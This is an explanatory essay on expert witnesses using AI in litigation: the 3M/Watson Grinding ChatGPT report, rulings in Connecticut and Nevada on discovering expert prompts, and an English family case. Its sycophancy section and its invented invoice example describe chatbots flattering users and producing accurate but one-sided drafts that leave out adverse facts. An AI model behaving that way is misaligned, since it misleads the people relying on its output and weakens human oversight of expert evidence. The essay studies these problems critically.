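The deposition then stopped for three hours while Autenrieth's side gathered his ChatGPT history, which came to about 350 pages. No judge had ordered him to hand it over.

In his first prompt, he explained that 3M had retained him "in defense of them in their lawsuits" and wrote, "I need to show that 3M met the standard of care and why." He uploaded hundreds of case documents. On June 10, he asked for "an exceptional expert witness report" that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at watson grinding". According to the logs, ChatGPT returned a draft 17 minutes later (Swift, 2026, *AI prompts in discovery*). The draft opened with a neutral statement that the author had been asked to evaluate whether 3M's technician met the standard of care. Further down the same page, it left the division of legal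 fault to the court but assigned 3M "0% technical causative responsibility".

Other prompts concerned the evidence itself. In one, Autenrieth uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked what he was looking at, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). CBS News reports that he also asked how particular machines worked and sought help undermining an opposing witness.

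### Which came first, the opinion or the prompt?

Autenrieth, his firm and 3M deny that ChatGPT formed his opinion. 3M told CBS News that Autenrieth used AI to help prepare the report "after independently reviewing the facts of the case and reaching his own conclusions". Autenrieth's lawyer, Janina Wojtkowski, said that he reviewed thousands of pages before using ChatGPT for formatting, structure and drafting. Nathan Knight, a vice president of KnightHawk Engineering, told Blaze Media that AI had helped him to review "questions, arguments, and counterarguments" but had not replaced his engineering judgment. Knight complained that the published excerpts were selective. Autenrieth testified at trial, "I don't believe that was wrong to do because I had an opinion already."

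Moye takes the opposite view. He says that Autenrieth relied exclusively on ChatGPT both to form his opinions and to write the report. He also says Autenrieth admitted at trial that his prompts favoured 3M.

Some of the evidence fits the defence. Autenrieth billed at least 174 hours at $475 an hour. If he spent all of that time reading, at two minutes a page, he could have read about 5,200 pages, which is consistent with his lawyer's account. An expert who has read the file might also ask a chatbot to identify a device in a photograph as a quick check, like looking up a model number.

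The first prompt is harder to explain because Autenrieth stated the conclusion and then asked ChatGPT for the reasons ("and why"). An engineer who had already worked out why the technicians met the standard would more likely have typed the reasons in, as Hancock says he did with his points for the *Kohls* declaration. Autenrieth may well have believed from the start that 3M had done nothing wrong, but his prompt suggests he was still looking for the reasons.

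His career does not settle the matter either. BIC Magazine lists jobs in maintenance, operations and reliability at Phillips 66, Dow Chemical and other companies. He could easily have worked with gas detectors in those jobs, but the magazine does not mention it.

The expert in the 3M explosion trial would be much easier to believe if he had written down his opinion before he opened ChatGPT, as Lehnert did in Ferlito with a full report. Even a page of dated notes would have helped, if it listed the service records he relied on, the standard he applied and the facts that troubled him.

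A court should want an expert to study the evidence, reach an opinion and only then use AI to write it up or test it. If an expert decides that the client is blameless before reading the file, the opinion is the expert's own but has little value. When Autenrieth said that he "had an opinion already", he was answering the charge that he had relied on ChatGPT to form his opinion, but he still needed to show that he had reached it from the evidence.

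### How much of the report did ChatGPT write?

At his deposition, Autenrieth first testified that "AI did not write my report". Moments later he said it had helped with "formatting and everything else". At trial he said it had helped him to draft "a straw man to build off of".

Published figures for ChatGPT's share of Autenrieth's report range from "more than 80%", which CBS News attributes to the plaintiffs, to 90%, which Scarinci Hollenbeck attribute to the plaintiffs' lawyer. Mondaq reports that Autenrieth agreed at trial to a range of 85 to 90%. Irish Legal News' *US*, relaying reporting by the technology site 404 Media, says he admitted that ChatGPT had created most of the report and that large parts matched its first output. His admission to "most" seems reliable because 404 Media had the court transcripts, as Koebler (2026) explains in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*. The exact percentage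 seems less reliable because it apparently came from a lawyer's question, not from a comparison of the report with ChatGPT's output.

Knowing the percentage more precisely would not help much in deciding whose opinion it was. If Autenrieth had rewritten ChatGPT's whole analysis in his own words, the share of AI text would have fallen to zero, but the reasoning would still have been ChatGPT's.

### Did the ChatGPT history cost 3M the trial?

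CBS News reports that 3M took Autenrieth off its witness list after the deposition and that the plaintiffs subpoenaed him to question him about his prompts. Irish Legal News and Mondaq also report that the plaintiffs called him. Knight, however, said in a statement that the other side challenged his qualifications and tried to stop him from giving his opinions, but that he was allowed to present them to the jury. Both accounts can be true if the plaintiffs made that challenge while 3M still planned to call him. Knight mentions a challenge to his qualifications, not to his use of AI, so the case is poor authority for the claim that a Texas court approved of a report like his.

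The jury heard about the prompts from the first day, when the plaintiffs' lawyer Rob Kwok played a clip from the deposition in his opening statement. On August 10, the jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors, according to Arnold & Itkin's *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), an announcement by one of the plaintiffs' law firms. ABC13 Houston's *Jury awards Watson Grinding explosion survivors more than $61 million* (2026) gives the same total. 3M says the evidence and the law do not support the verdict, and it plans to appeal.

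Adam Lewis, another of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told CBS News that calling Autenrieth had affected the outcome. He may be right, but jurors do not give reasons, and the results of the other trials make it very hard to tell. *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial* (Casady, 2026) reported that a different jury unanimously cleared 3M in May after less than five hours of deliberation.

| Trial | Plaintiffs | Result | Average award |
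|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 5 | $37.9 million | $7.6 million |
| November 2025 | 7 | $118 million | $16.9 million |
| May 2026 | 6 business owners | 3M cleared | None |
| August 2026 | 24 | $61.5 million | $2.6 million |

The awards don't show whether ChatGPT helped or hurt 3M, because the plaintiffs had different injuries and losses, and the May trial had a different judge and jury. Comparing only the last two trials might suggest that ChatGPT cost 3M $61.5 million. But two juries had already found against 3M in 2025, before it hired Autenrieth, and they awarded much more to each plaintiff, so a comparison of average awards could suggest that ChatGPT saved 3M money.

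The August jury also nearly failed to reach a verdict. *Jury Finds 3M Partially Responsible for Fatal 2020 Explosion, Awards $62.3M* (Casady, 2026) reports that the jurors sent four notes saying they were deadlocked 9–3 before they reached one, nearly three full days into deliberation. (The headline total is slightly higher than the one other sources give.) A Texas jury of twelve generally needs ten votes, so one more juror could have been enough. Either the prompts or the service records might have persuaded that juror.

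Even if the prompts did matter, they could have hurt 3M in two ways. Jurors may have trusted the company less because its expert had set out to clear it, or 3M may have been left without a credible engineer of its own to say that the technicians did their job. A mock trial could separate these effects. One group of jurors would hear the case with no such expert, another would hear a credible expert, and a third would hear a credible expert and then see the prompts.

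### Why a chatbot tends to agree

Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo who studies AI in law, told CBS News that chatbots are "sycophantic" and give slanted answers because they try to please the user. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to favour what the user seems to want over what is accurate.

A model's tendency to agree with users comes at least partly from training. Developers collect people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so a model can score well by agreeing with them, even if nobody intended to teach it that. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started to flatter users excessively. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions.

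Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on questions about users' own behaviour. The models endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often than people did. Volunteers who discussed personal conflicts with a model rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more. The questions were about relationships, not gas detectors, and newer models may behave differently, so the 50% figure is weak evidence about engineering reports. The volunteers' ratings are more worrying for human oversight, because an expert will probably think a draft is good if it agrees with him.

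Sycophancy is only part of what went wrong in Houston. Autenrieth told ChatGPT to show that 3M was 0% at fault, and a model without any sycophancy might have followed that instruction and written the same draft, perhaps with a warning that the evidence did not support it. Sycophancy matters more for prompts that look harmless. Autenrieth had already said that he was working for 3M's defence, so a later, neutrally worded question such as "Did the technicians follow the procedure?" could still get a slanted answer.

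According to Mondaq, ChatGPT did criticise one sentence in his draft, which said that 3M was 0% responsible. It called the sentence amateurish and an "easy target" for a lawyer, and the sentence did not appear in the final report. This advice was about making the report more persuasive, and it did not make the analysis any less favourable to 3M.

### Two prompts about the same invoices

Autenrieth would have had difficulty removing the slant by reading the draft more carefully, because a slanted description can still be accurate. In the 3M trial, for example, the jury heard two descriptions of the service invoices that could both be accurate. 3M's lawyer, Zandra Foley, showed that on page after page the technicians had noted that the detection system was not communicating properly with the plant's industrial computer, which was a necessary part of the warning system. She said Watson did nothing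 about it. Kwok also showed the jury three years of invoices, but he argued that the technicians' notes were unclear, at best, about whether the system was working or whether anyone needed to take further action.

Suppose an expert gives these invoices to a chatbot with one of two prompts. The passages below are invented, but they keep to what the lawyers said about the invoices.

| | Neutral prompt | Loaded prompt |
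|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Set out the best evidence that the technicians met the standard of care and the best evidence that they did not. | Show that the technicians met the standard of care. |
| Possible output | The technicians repeatedly recorded a communication fault, and Watson did not act on it. The notes do not make clear whether the system still worked or what Watson needed to do. | The technicians repeatedly recorded a communication fault, and Watson did not act on it. |
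| False statements | None | None |
| Missing evidence | None of the points above | The unclear notes |

An expert who proofreads the second passage against the invoices will find that every word is correct. Proofreading only tests the sentences that are there, so it doesn't check for the one ChatGPT left out. In a longer report, the omissions could be much larger. If the file contains five important facts that help 3M and five that hurt it, a draft might include all five that help and only one that hurts. The expert could verify all six and truthfully say that the report contains no factual errors, although it leaves out four of the five facts against 3M.

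The slant can affect the analysis as well as the choice of facts. A tool used to find a defence may choose the more lenient of two industry standards, treat a missing record as evidence that nothing went wrong, or consider only causes for which Watson was responsible. Each choice might be defensible, and the expert may not notice that there were alternatives.

The expert has to go back to the file to find what is missing. Ideally, he would list the facts on each side before asking for a draft, then check that the draft deals with all of them. He could also start a new conversation, without saying which side hired him, and ask for the strongest case against his opinion. If Autenrieth's 350 pages contain such requests, they would support Knight's claim that he was reviewing counterarguments. But a chatbot can miss the same document twice, so the expert still has to read the file.

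Loaded instructions are much older than chatbots. Swift, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, argues that companies have long been able to let consultants know what they wanted without writing it down, whereas a chatbot needs explicit instructions. On his view, the prompt only exposed a bias that would once have stayed hidden. That is plausible, and the American doctor in the Northern Irish family case selected the helpful half of the evidence without any AI. Still, ChatGPT gave Autenrieth a full set of arguments in 17 minutes. An engineer building the same case by hand would have had to go through the invoices, and might have noticed the unclear notes.

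Swift also expects experts to become more careful about what they type. They could ask for five different framings of the evidence and use the one that suits the client, leaving no record of what they wanted. A neutral prompt is therefore only weak evidence that the expert was neutral. Opposing lawyers will also need to ask which facts count against the opinion, and why the expert did not find them decisive. Autenrieth should have been able to answer from the invoices alone.

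## Whether the other side may see the expert's prompts: the Connecticut and Nevada rulings

Josh Autenrieth's side handed over his ChatGPT history without being ordered to. If it had refused, the jury in Houston might never have heard about his prompts. Unless a record of an expert's work with an AI tool exists and the opponent has a legal right to see it, the court has little more than the expert's word that he or she directed and checked the tool.

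Best Law Firms' *Are Your Expert's AI Prompts Discoverable?* argues more broadly that an opponent who cannot see what went into an AI system cannot meaningfully test the expert's approach. That goes a little too far, because an opponent can recalculate a figure or look up a citation without seeing the prompts, although it is much harder to discover what a tool left out.

In US federal courts, Rule 26 governs access to the record, and two judges applied it differently in the autumn of 2026. In Connecticut, Judge Vernon Oliver upheld an order to disclose the prompts that an expert's assistant had used to filter documents. In Nevada, Judge Anne Traum protected an expert's prompts but ordered his side to produce some of the AI's answers.

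### What Rule 26 discloses and protects

Rule 26 governs discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand information from the other. It requires an expert's report to state the basis and reasons for each opinion and to list the "facts or data considered" in forming them. The expert's side must disclose both without waiting for a request. The opponent can then ask for other relevant material.

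Courts read "considered" broadly. According to Scarinci Hollenbeck, it commonly covers whatever the expert received, read or wrote while forming the opinion, even if the expert says it didn't affect the opinion. The rulemaking committee told courts to include material from any source that contains "factual ingredients". For this reason, the court in *Wenk v. O'Reilly* refused to protect an expert's own notes.

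Since 2010, the rule has also protected drafts of the report and most communications between the expert and the lawyers. The opponent can still find out what the expert earned, which facts the lawyers supplied and which assumptions they told the expert to make. Before 2010, opponents routinely asked for drafts and correspondence, and the committee concluded that this raised costs and drove communications "underground".

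A separate provision protects material that a party prepares for trial, especially "mental impressions", usually a lawyer's thoughts about the case. Courts have been reluctant to extend this protection to an expert's own thoughts. As Scarinci Hollenbeck explains, federal appeals courts held in two cases brought by the Republic of Ecuador that testifying experts get only the protections added in 2010.

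These provisions were written with reports, letters and notes in mind. A single conversation with a chatbot can include case documents, an assumption from the client's lawyer, a summary of evidence and a draft paragraph, so the other side may be entitled to see some parts of it but not others.

### "AI as a sieve"

The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, sued Shell companies in 2021 over a fuel terminal on the New Haven waterfront. CLF says the companies failed to prepare the terminal for rising seas and stronger storms, and Shell calls the claims unfounded. The case is usually called *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, although the latest ruling names another defendant, Equilon Enterprises, instead.

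CLF hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, to give an opinion on what Shell knew about these risks and when. She had to work from a large collection of documents that Shell had produced. Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026), by the litigator Kelly Twigger, and Donovan (2026), in *Shell Wins AI Disclosure Ruling*, describe how she and her research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, narrowed it down. Donovan runs a campaign website about Shell and drafted his account with ChatGPT's help, but the two agree on the main steps:

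1. Oreskes and Kaurov discussed what to look for, such as documents about sea-level rise.
2. Kaurov processed Shell's documents on a Microsoft cloud server, which CLF says it rented only for this case.
3. He sent queries to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. He used the prompts and answers "interactively", which presumably means that he read each answer before deciding what to ask next.
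4. The models returned lists of Bates numbers, the serial numbers that lawyers put on documents they hand over.
5. Oreskes read the listed documents herself and wrote her report.

At her deposition in September 2025, Oreskes said she had used "AI as a sieve" to find documents that could be relevant to a question. She also testified that AI had generated nothing in the report.

On this account, Oreskes's oversight was far better than Autenrieth's. She read the evidence, and she reached and wrote up her opinion without the model. Shell objected that the AI might have hallucinated, but that is a weak objection to a list of documents, because Oreskes would have noticed that a document did not exist or was irrelevant when she tried to read it.

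But reading every document on the list does not reveal which documents are missing. Suppose that after a storm, an engineer at the terminal wrote a memo proposing to raise the pumps by two feet, without mentioning the sea. A prompt asking for documents that discuss sea-level rise might miss the memo, and a prompt asking for documents in which Shell admitted a risk would be more likely to miss it. If the memo shows that the company was preparing for floods, its absence hurts Shell.

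Shell is better placed than most opponents because the documents are its own. Its lawyers can find such a memo and ask Oreskes why she ignored it. But without the prompts, they may not be able to tell whether she thought the memo unimportant or never saw it. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, they also asked for a list of the documents given to the AI, and CLF declined to provide it. Without that list, Shell cannot be sure that Kaurov uploaded the memo.

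### Were they prompts or search terms?

CLF argued that Oreskes had used "search terms" rather than prompts, and that it had already disclosed them all. At Oreskes's deposition, Shell's lawyer described a prompt as a request for the AI to do some analysis, and she replied that hers had only sifted documents by keyword.

Twigger rejects the distinction between search terms and prompts. A language model has no separate mode for search terms, so anything Kaurov sent to GPT-4o was a prompt. He would also have needed to send more than a keyword. A typical instruction might tell the model to read a document, decide whether it discusses sea-level rise and return its number if it does. CLF had disclosed the keyword but not the rest of the instruction.

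She is right about the technology, and the missing words could matter a good deal, because "mentions sea-level rise" and "is relevant to sea-level rise" would probably produce different lists. But if Kaurov used one standard instruction and changed only the topic, CLF could disclose nearly the whole method by adding a single sentence to its list of terms. If he rewrote the instruction after each set of results, the list would leave out much more of the method.

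In that case, the discarded prompts would matter too. Cox (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, describes an order in a copyright dispute that covered prompts that lawyers had drafted for witnesses. Cox argues that if a witness describes the prompts as simple, the other side can ask how many attempts failed and what the witness filtered out. If five versions of Kaurov's instruction produced five different lists and Oreskes read only the last, Shell would have good reason to ask about the other four.

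### The missing log

CLF says that it cannot produce the prompts because nobody kept them. Its account has become firmer over time. In August 2025, it told Shell that it had stored no "experimental prompts". In December, Kaurov declared that he "did not export or preserve a complete native prompt/output log". By June 2026, CLF said that no log existed in any form. All three statements could be true, but Kaurov's use of "complete" does not rule out a partial record.

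CLF could look in at least two other places. Twigger points out that Microsoft may keep prompts and answers temporarily to monitor for abuse, so CLF should ask the company what it still has, though after more than a year it may well have nothing. Kaurov's own code seems more promising. Since he used an API, he probably sent the documents to the models with a program, which may still contain his instructions even if he never saved the answers.

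JetStream Security's *Federal Magistrate Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Discoverable Methodology* suggests that CLF needs the missing prompts to prove its defence that the AI only filtered documents and did not form opinions. This seems only partly right, because Oreskes can show that the opinions are hers by explaining them under questioning, document by document. Without the prompts, though, she cannot easily show that the filter was fair or that it found most of the important documents.

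### The magistrate judge's order

In December 2025, the defendants asked the court to compel CLF to hand over the AI materials or sanction it for evidence it had not preserved, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil Co*. Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish granted the request for prompts on May 18, 2026, in a short docket entry. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (2026) quotes most of the entry. Farrish rejected three arguments.

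CLF first argued that an expert's prompts are outside the scope of discovery. Farrish replied that an expert's methodology is "fair ground for discovery", and that Oreskes's methodology included the way she had reduced Shell's documents to a working set.

CLF then relied on an August 2024 agreement in which the parties had promised not to seek each other's expert notes, drafts and certain communications. CLF argued that prompts were notes. The agreement did not mention AI, and Farrish held that an agreement must be "quite clear" before it can block relevant discovery.

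Finally, CLF said it had nothing left to produce. Courts normally accept such a statement if it is made in good faith. But Kaurov's declaration had used the word "prompt", which gave Shell solid evidence to doubt that there were only search terms. Farrish did not find that CLF was hiding anything, but he ordered it to revise its written responses and either disclose the prompts or, after a diligent search, sign a statement that it had none. If that statement later proves false, Shell can ask for sanctions.

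The order covered "prompts and/or queries" used by Oreskes or her team. An article in the National Law Review notes that the order did not require CLF to produce every output, although Shell had asked for outputs too. The lists of Bates numbers could be at least as useful to Shell as the prompts, because they would show which documents reached Oreskes.

### Judge Oliver's second ground

CLF objected, and Judge Oliver suspended the order on June 3 while he considered the objection. Mondaq's *Court Orders Disclosure Of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, called the order's precedential basis "thin". CLF pointed out that the one decision Farrish had cited on methodology concerned the discovery of facts, not of expert opinions. It also argued that he should have applied the narrower rule on "facts or data considered", because the AI only culled documents and Oreskes never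 considered the prompts when forming her opinions.

In June, Twigger thought CLF's best chance was a procedural argument. Shell had asked for the prompts by email and letter, and courts usually enforce only formal requests. But CLF had answered in September 2025 with signed objections that did not mention the lack of a formal request, which may have weakened the argument.

Oliver overruled every objection in November. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that he gave a second reason. Rule 26 requires a report to disclose the basis of the expert's opinions, and he held that this basis includes the prompts an expert's team uses to choose which documents the expert will review.

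The second ground may be more important. Under Farrish's reasoning, the opponent has to know about the AI use and ask for the prompts. If the prompts are part of the basis for the opinion, the expert's side must disclose them with the report, even if nobody asks. Experts who leave them out risk exclusion, because Rule 37 generally bars a party from using information it should have disclosed unless the failure was justified or harmless. The second ground also answers CLF's objection that Oreskes never "considered" the prompts, because disclosing the basis of an opinion is a separate requirement.

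A lawyer has always been able to ask a historian at a deposition how she chose her documents, though historians have long sent assistants into archives and few reports reproduce the instructions. An answer such as "I told my assistant to bring me only the letters about flooding" would plainly bear on her opinion, and a prompt records that kind of instruction more exactly. How she found the documents is therefore relevant even if, as one can object, the basis of her opinion is the documents she read.

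The court probably issued the ruling on November 20, the date given by Donovan, who links to the order, and by Minerva26's chronology of the case. Minerva26 also lists the ruling as signed on November 6 and 11. On December 2, Scarinci Hollenbeck still described Farrish's order as stayed. Oliver has lifted the stay, and CLF has until December 18, 2026 to comply.

### Forty pages of ChatGPT in Nevada

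Tom Melton, the plaintiff's expert in *Villanueva v. Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department*, used AI more extensively than Oreskes. The civil rights case was about the plaintiff's detention in a Las Vegas jail. At his deposition in October 2025, Melton said he had used ChatGPT to help research and draft his report. The plaintiff had not disclosed this when the defendants subpoenaed everything Melton had considered, and then refused to hand over Melton's 40-page ChatGPT history.

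Mayer Brown's *Federal Court Splits On Disclosure Of Expert Witness AI Prompts* (2026) describes what happened next. Magistrate Judge Albregts ordered the plaintiff to produce all 40 pages because Melton had considered them in forming his opinions. On September 29, 2026, Judge Traum held that ordering production of the whole history was wrong, and divided it up:

- The plaintiff had to produce ChatGPT's summaries of court decisions on excessive force. Melton had consulted them to reach his opinion, so they were "facts or data", even if he had used them only for reference. The history was also the only place where the defendants could look for the hallucinated citations they alleged.
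- Melton's prompts and questions were protected. Traum compared them to online research queries and held that a question is not something an expert can consider as facts or data. The prompts would also reveal his "mental impressions or strategy".
- An outline of likely deposition questions was protected, because Melton had used it to prepare for questioning, not to form his opinion.
- Text that ChatGPT had written for the report was protected as a draft. Melton had pasted some of it into his report.

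She also rejected the argument that Melton had given up protection by sharing material with ChatGPT, reasoning that ChatGPT "is not a person". The defendants can still challenge his reliance on it at trial.

Traum's division works well for the deposition outline. Asking a chatbot for the hardest questions about an opinion is useful, and experts would be less likely to do it if the opponent could use the answer to question them. The division works less well for the summaries. If Melton had asked only for decisions in which a detainee won, ChatGPT could have given him an accurate but one-sided summary, and the defendants could not tell from the summary alone whether he had asked for that selection. They can ask him at trial, but they cannot check his answer against the prompt.

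A question can also contain facts. A prompt such as "Assume the officers knew he was ill. Was the force reasonable?" includes an assumption that may decide the answer. If a lawyer had told Melton to assume this and he had relied on it, Rule 26 would let the defendants find out. It would be odd to protect the same assumption because Melton had typed it into ChatGPT.

### Is a prompt a method or a thought?

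Older disputes about software support treating a prompt as a method. Lawyers have used programs to sort large document collections for well over a decade, and Twigger notes that courts since *Da Silva Moore* (2012) have allowed discovery of search terms, sampling rules and instructions for coding documents. On this view, Kaurov's prompt was another software setting. Shell argued in June, as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can’t Delay* (2026), that there should be no "special, unwritten discovery rules" for AI.

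The opposite view is that a prompt is a thought that happens to be written down. *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* (Clark, 2026) quotes Melissa Weberman, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, as saying that some people use AI almost like Google, and that lawyers had never thought of Google searches as discoverable. A person working through a problem may type naive, mistaken or deliberately provocative questions, and an opponent could quote any of them out of context.

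The Google comparison suits Melton better than Oreskes. A web search usually adds to what an expert already knows, and a poor query does little harm if the expert reads widely. Kaurov's prompts removed documents from a fixed collection, so a poor prompt could permanently hide evidence from Oreskes.

The deeper problem with the second view is that the court wants to examine an expert's thoughts. Mental impressions are protected mainly so that lawyers can prepare a case in private, and lawyers, unlike experts, do not testify about their reasoning. The appeals courts in the two Ecuador cases drew a similar distinction. A third decision, *Republic of Ecuador v. Mackay*, binds the Nevada court. Traum cited it for her broad reading of "facts or data", but the judges in that case also refused to treat all of a testifying expert's materials as protected trial preparation. That makes her protection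 of Melton's mental impressions the most doubtful part of her ruling, although the rule on drafts may still cover many of the same prompts.

### Can both rulings be right?

Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026), published before *Villanueva*, suggests that courts care less about the technology than about who wrote a prompt, for what purpose and under what terms of service. Other federal rulings fit this pattern. According to Twigger, courts protected the prompts of people representing themselves, but not those of a criminal defendant who used a public chatbot without direction from his lawyer.

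The purpose of the prompts also explains much of the difference between the Connecticut and Nevada rulings. Kaurov used prompts to select evidence, while Melton used many of his to draft text or prepare for questioning. The table applies each judge's reasoning to both kinds of use, and to an instruction like Autenrieth's. Entries marked with an asterisk are the judges' actual decisions, and the rest are guesses.

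| What the prompt did | Connecticut reasoning | Nevada reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Selected the documents the expert read | Disclose the prompt* | Protect the prompt, disclose the documents |
| Produced summaries the expert consulted | Disclose the prompt if it decided what the expert saw | Protect the prompt, disclose the summaries* |
| Drafted part of the report | Protect it as a draft | Protect the prompt and the text* |
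| Prepared the expert for a deposition | Protect it | Protect the outline* |
| Told the tool which conclusion to support | Unclear | Protect the prompt |

The judges would probably agree about drafting and deposition preparation but disagree about selection, because Traum protected questions in general terms and compared them to research queries. Mayer Brown concludes that the two courts "disagree squarely on prompts". Neither ruling binds other judges.

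The last row is the most troubling. Autenrieth's instruction to show that 3M was 0% at fault was the clearest evidence of poor oversight in any of these cases. A court following Traum's reasoning would probably have protected it from disclosure as strategy or as part of a draft. Oliver's reasoning might not require disclosure either, because the instruction specified a conclusion rather than a set of documents.

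A better test might be whether the opponent can fairly assess the expert's evidence without seeing the prompt. An opponent reading a list of documents needs to know how the model chose them, and one reading a summary needs to know what the expert asked it to summarise. The opponent would also need to see an instruction to support a particular conclusion, because it affects every choice of evidence in the draft, but not a request to shorten a paragraph or predict a lawyer's questions. Judges would sometimes have to read a disputed prompt history privately to apply this test, as Traum did with Melton's 40 pages.

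### Would disclosure discourage careful records?

An expert who saves every prompt may have to give the other side hundreds of pages, while one who saves nothing may only have to sign a statement that nothing exists. If the second expert faces no other consequence, a duty to disclose prompts would reward experts for deleting them. The committee had seen something similar before 2010, when the prospect of disclosure led experts and lawyers to communicate in ways that left no record. Some experts might now switch off their chat history, or have an assistant run the searches and report the results by telephone.

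The answer depends on what courts do about missing records. Farrish did not impose sanctions. Under Rule 37(e), if a party loses electronic information it should have taken reasonable steps to keep, and nobody can replace it, a court can order measures to cure the harm. The court can impose the harshest penalties, such as dismissal, only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information.

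Twigger thinks CLF may be at risk under this rule because CLF knew how important the AI review was to Oreskes's testimony. CLF can reasonably reply that Kaurov began the review in March 2025, more than a year before any federal court had ordered an expert to disclose prompts, and that many careful lawyers would not have thought to save the prompts. Experts who start work now will find that excuse much harder to use.

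Rule 702 gives experts a better reason to keep records, because the side calling the expert must show that the method was reliable. A motion to exclude Oreskes was pending in June, and if the judge doubts the filter, CLF will have to defend it without the prompts. CLF could still have someone read a random sample of the documents the models rejected, which would measure what the filter missed more directly than examining the prompts. Courts should probably consider such a check, so that an expert who has lost a log still has a reason to test the work.

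Parties can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing on the rules before their experts start. On November 4, 2026, the court in *Air-Evac EMS v. Aetna*, another Connecticut case, approved an agreement that protects AI prompts, outputs and logs, including those used in expert work. Duane Morris' *Protecting AI Work Product Without Blocking Expert Discovery* (2026) points out that the agreement still requires the expert disclosures in Rule 26(a)(2). About two weeks later, Oliver held that those disclosures include prompts used to select an expert's documents. An expert in *Air-Evac* who filters documents with AI may therefore have to disclose the prompts despite the agreement.

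## A social worker's report generated from her notes: Cornwall Council v M and F

The parties in Connecticut and Nevada needed court rulings to find out how the other side's expert had used AI. In *Cornwall Council v M and F* (2026), an English expert's own reports contained some evidence of her AI use, because she had left Microsoft Copilot's comments on its drafting among the paragraphs.

Cornwall Council asked the Family Court for care orders for three children. These orders let a council make the main decisions about where a child lives. An independent social worker wrote several reports for the case, but Judge Flexman could not place significant weight on her evidence, partly because of how the social worker had used AI. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, this appears to be the first English decision to consider an expert's use of AI in detail, because *Abbott v MOD*, the hearing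 loss case, dealt with the point only briefly.

### How the expert's account changed

The expert did not disclose any AI use in her original report. She later said that she had used Copilot to organise and structure information and to help with drafting, but not to generate evidence, carry out analysis or form conclusions. She also said that she had reviewed, amended and verified all the content. In the witness box she confirmed that she used AI for spelling and grammar, then added that it had generated the whole of one report from her notes. She maintained that the contents were her professional opinion.

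Her statements may not contradict each other, because her written explanation was about the original report and she may have been describing a later one in court. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer does not say which report she meant. If she meant the original, her written explanation badly understated what Copilot did. If she meant a later one, the written explanation could have been accurate, but she then gave Copilot much more of the work and did not say so until she gave evidence.

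She may also have believed everything she said. An expert who has visited the family, taken the notes and agreed with the conclusion could honestly describe a generated report as help with drafting. Autenrieth, 3M's expert in the Houston trial, was similarly vague about ChatGPT's part in his report. A lawyer who hears "it helped me draft" should ask to see what the expert had written before using the tool.

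The social worker's initial silence about using AI in her original report probably broke no express rule on AI, because the English rules for experts did not contain one. That may change, as the Civil Justice Council has since proposed a declaration. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a judge has told experts to be open about their use of AI in the meantime. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer does not list the social worker's initial silence among Flexman's reasons for discounting the evidence.

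The expert was at least right to use Copilot in a closed system, which keeps what users type away from the public and other customers. That matters a great deal in a case about children. Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools Waives Client Confidentiality* describes an immigration ruling in which the tribunal said that putting confidential documents into ChatGPT placed them in the public domain. The tribunal thought closed tools such as Copilot could summarise documents without this risk. But a closed system only protects the information and doesn't ensure that the expert did the analysis herself.

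### The comments Copilot left behind

Two of the expert's later reports contained Copilot's remarks about their wording and presentation. One praised a version's brevity and its chances of surviving cross-examination, and the other was about keeping a balanced, analytical tone. Chatbots often put such remarks before or after the requested text, so a user who copies the whole answer copies them too.

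Flexman took the stray comments as proof that human oversight had been inadequate. That is hard to dispute for the final versions. A sentence praising the report's chances under cross-examination is much easier to spot than a wrong date, and it appeared in a document about whether children should live with their parents. A careful reader might miss one such comment but is unlikely to miss one in both reports. If a careful final reading catches a stray comment 95% of the time, and the two readings are independent, the chance of missing one in both is 1 in 400.

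The comments are weaker evidence of whether the earlier drafts were checked. An expert could check a draft line by line, ask Copilot to shorten it and paste in the result without reading it again. Something similar happened in *Concord*, where the lawyers had the right article but Claude introduced errors when formatting the citation. The expert would still be at fault, because she signs the final version and the shortening may have removed a "probably" or an inconvenient fact, but that fault would be different from never having checked the analysis.

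The comments also do not show who wrote the analysis. Both were about wording and presentation, which fits the drafting help the expert had already admitted. Her own oral evidence established that Copilot had generated a whole report.

The remark about cross-examination also raises a question about her independence, because an expert who asks for a version that will withstand questioning is thinking like an advocate. Copilot may equally have added the remark without being asked, since a chatbot editing an expert report can easily predict what its user would like to hear. Her prompt would probably show which happened, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer does not mention the court seeing any prompts.

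A Californian judge encountered the same kind of evidence in July 2026, at a routine hearing in Yolo County on a defendant's progress in a treatment programme. The Davis Vanguard, a local news site, reported that the prosecutor noticed the sentence "Here's a polished professional version" in the treatment provider's report. Judge Catherine Hohenwarter said AI-generated language was not acceptable in reports to the court and told the defence lawyer to let the provider know. She imposed no sanction, and the defendant stayed in the programme.

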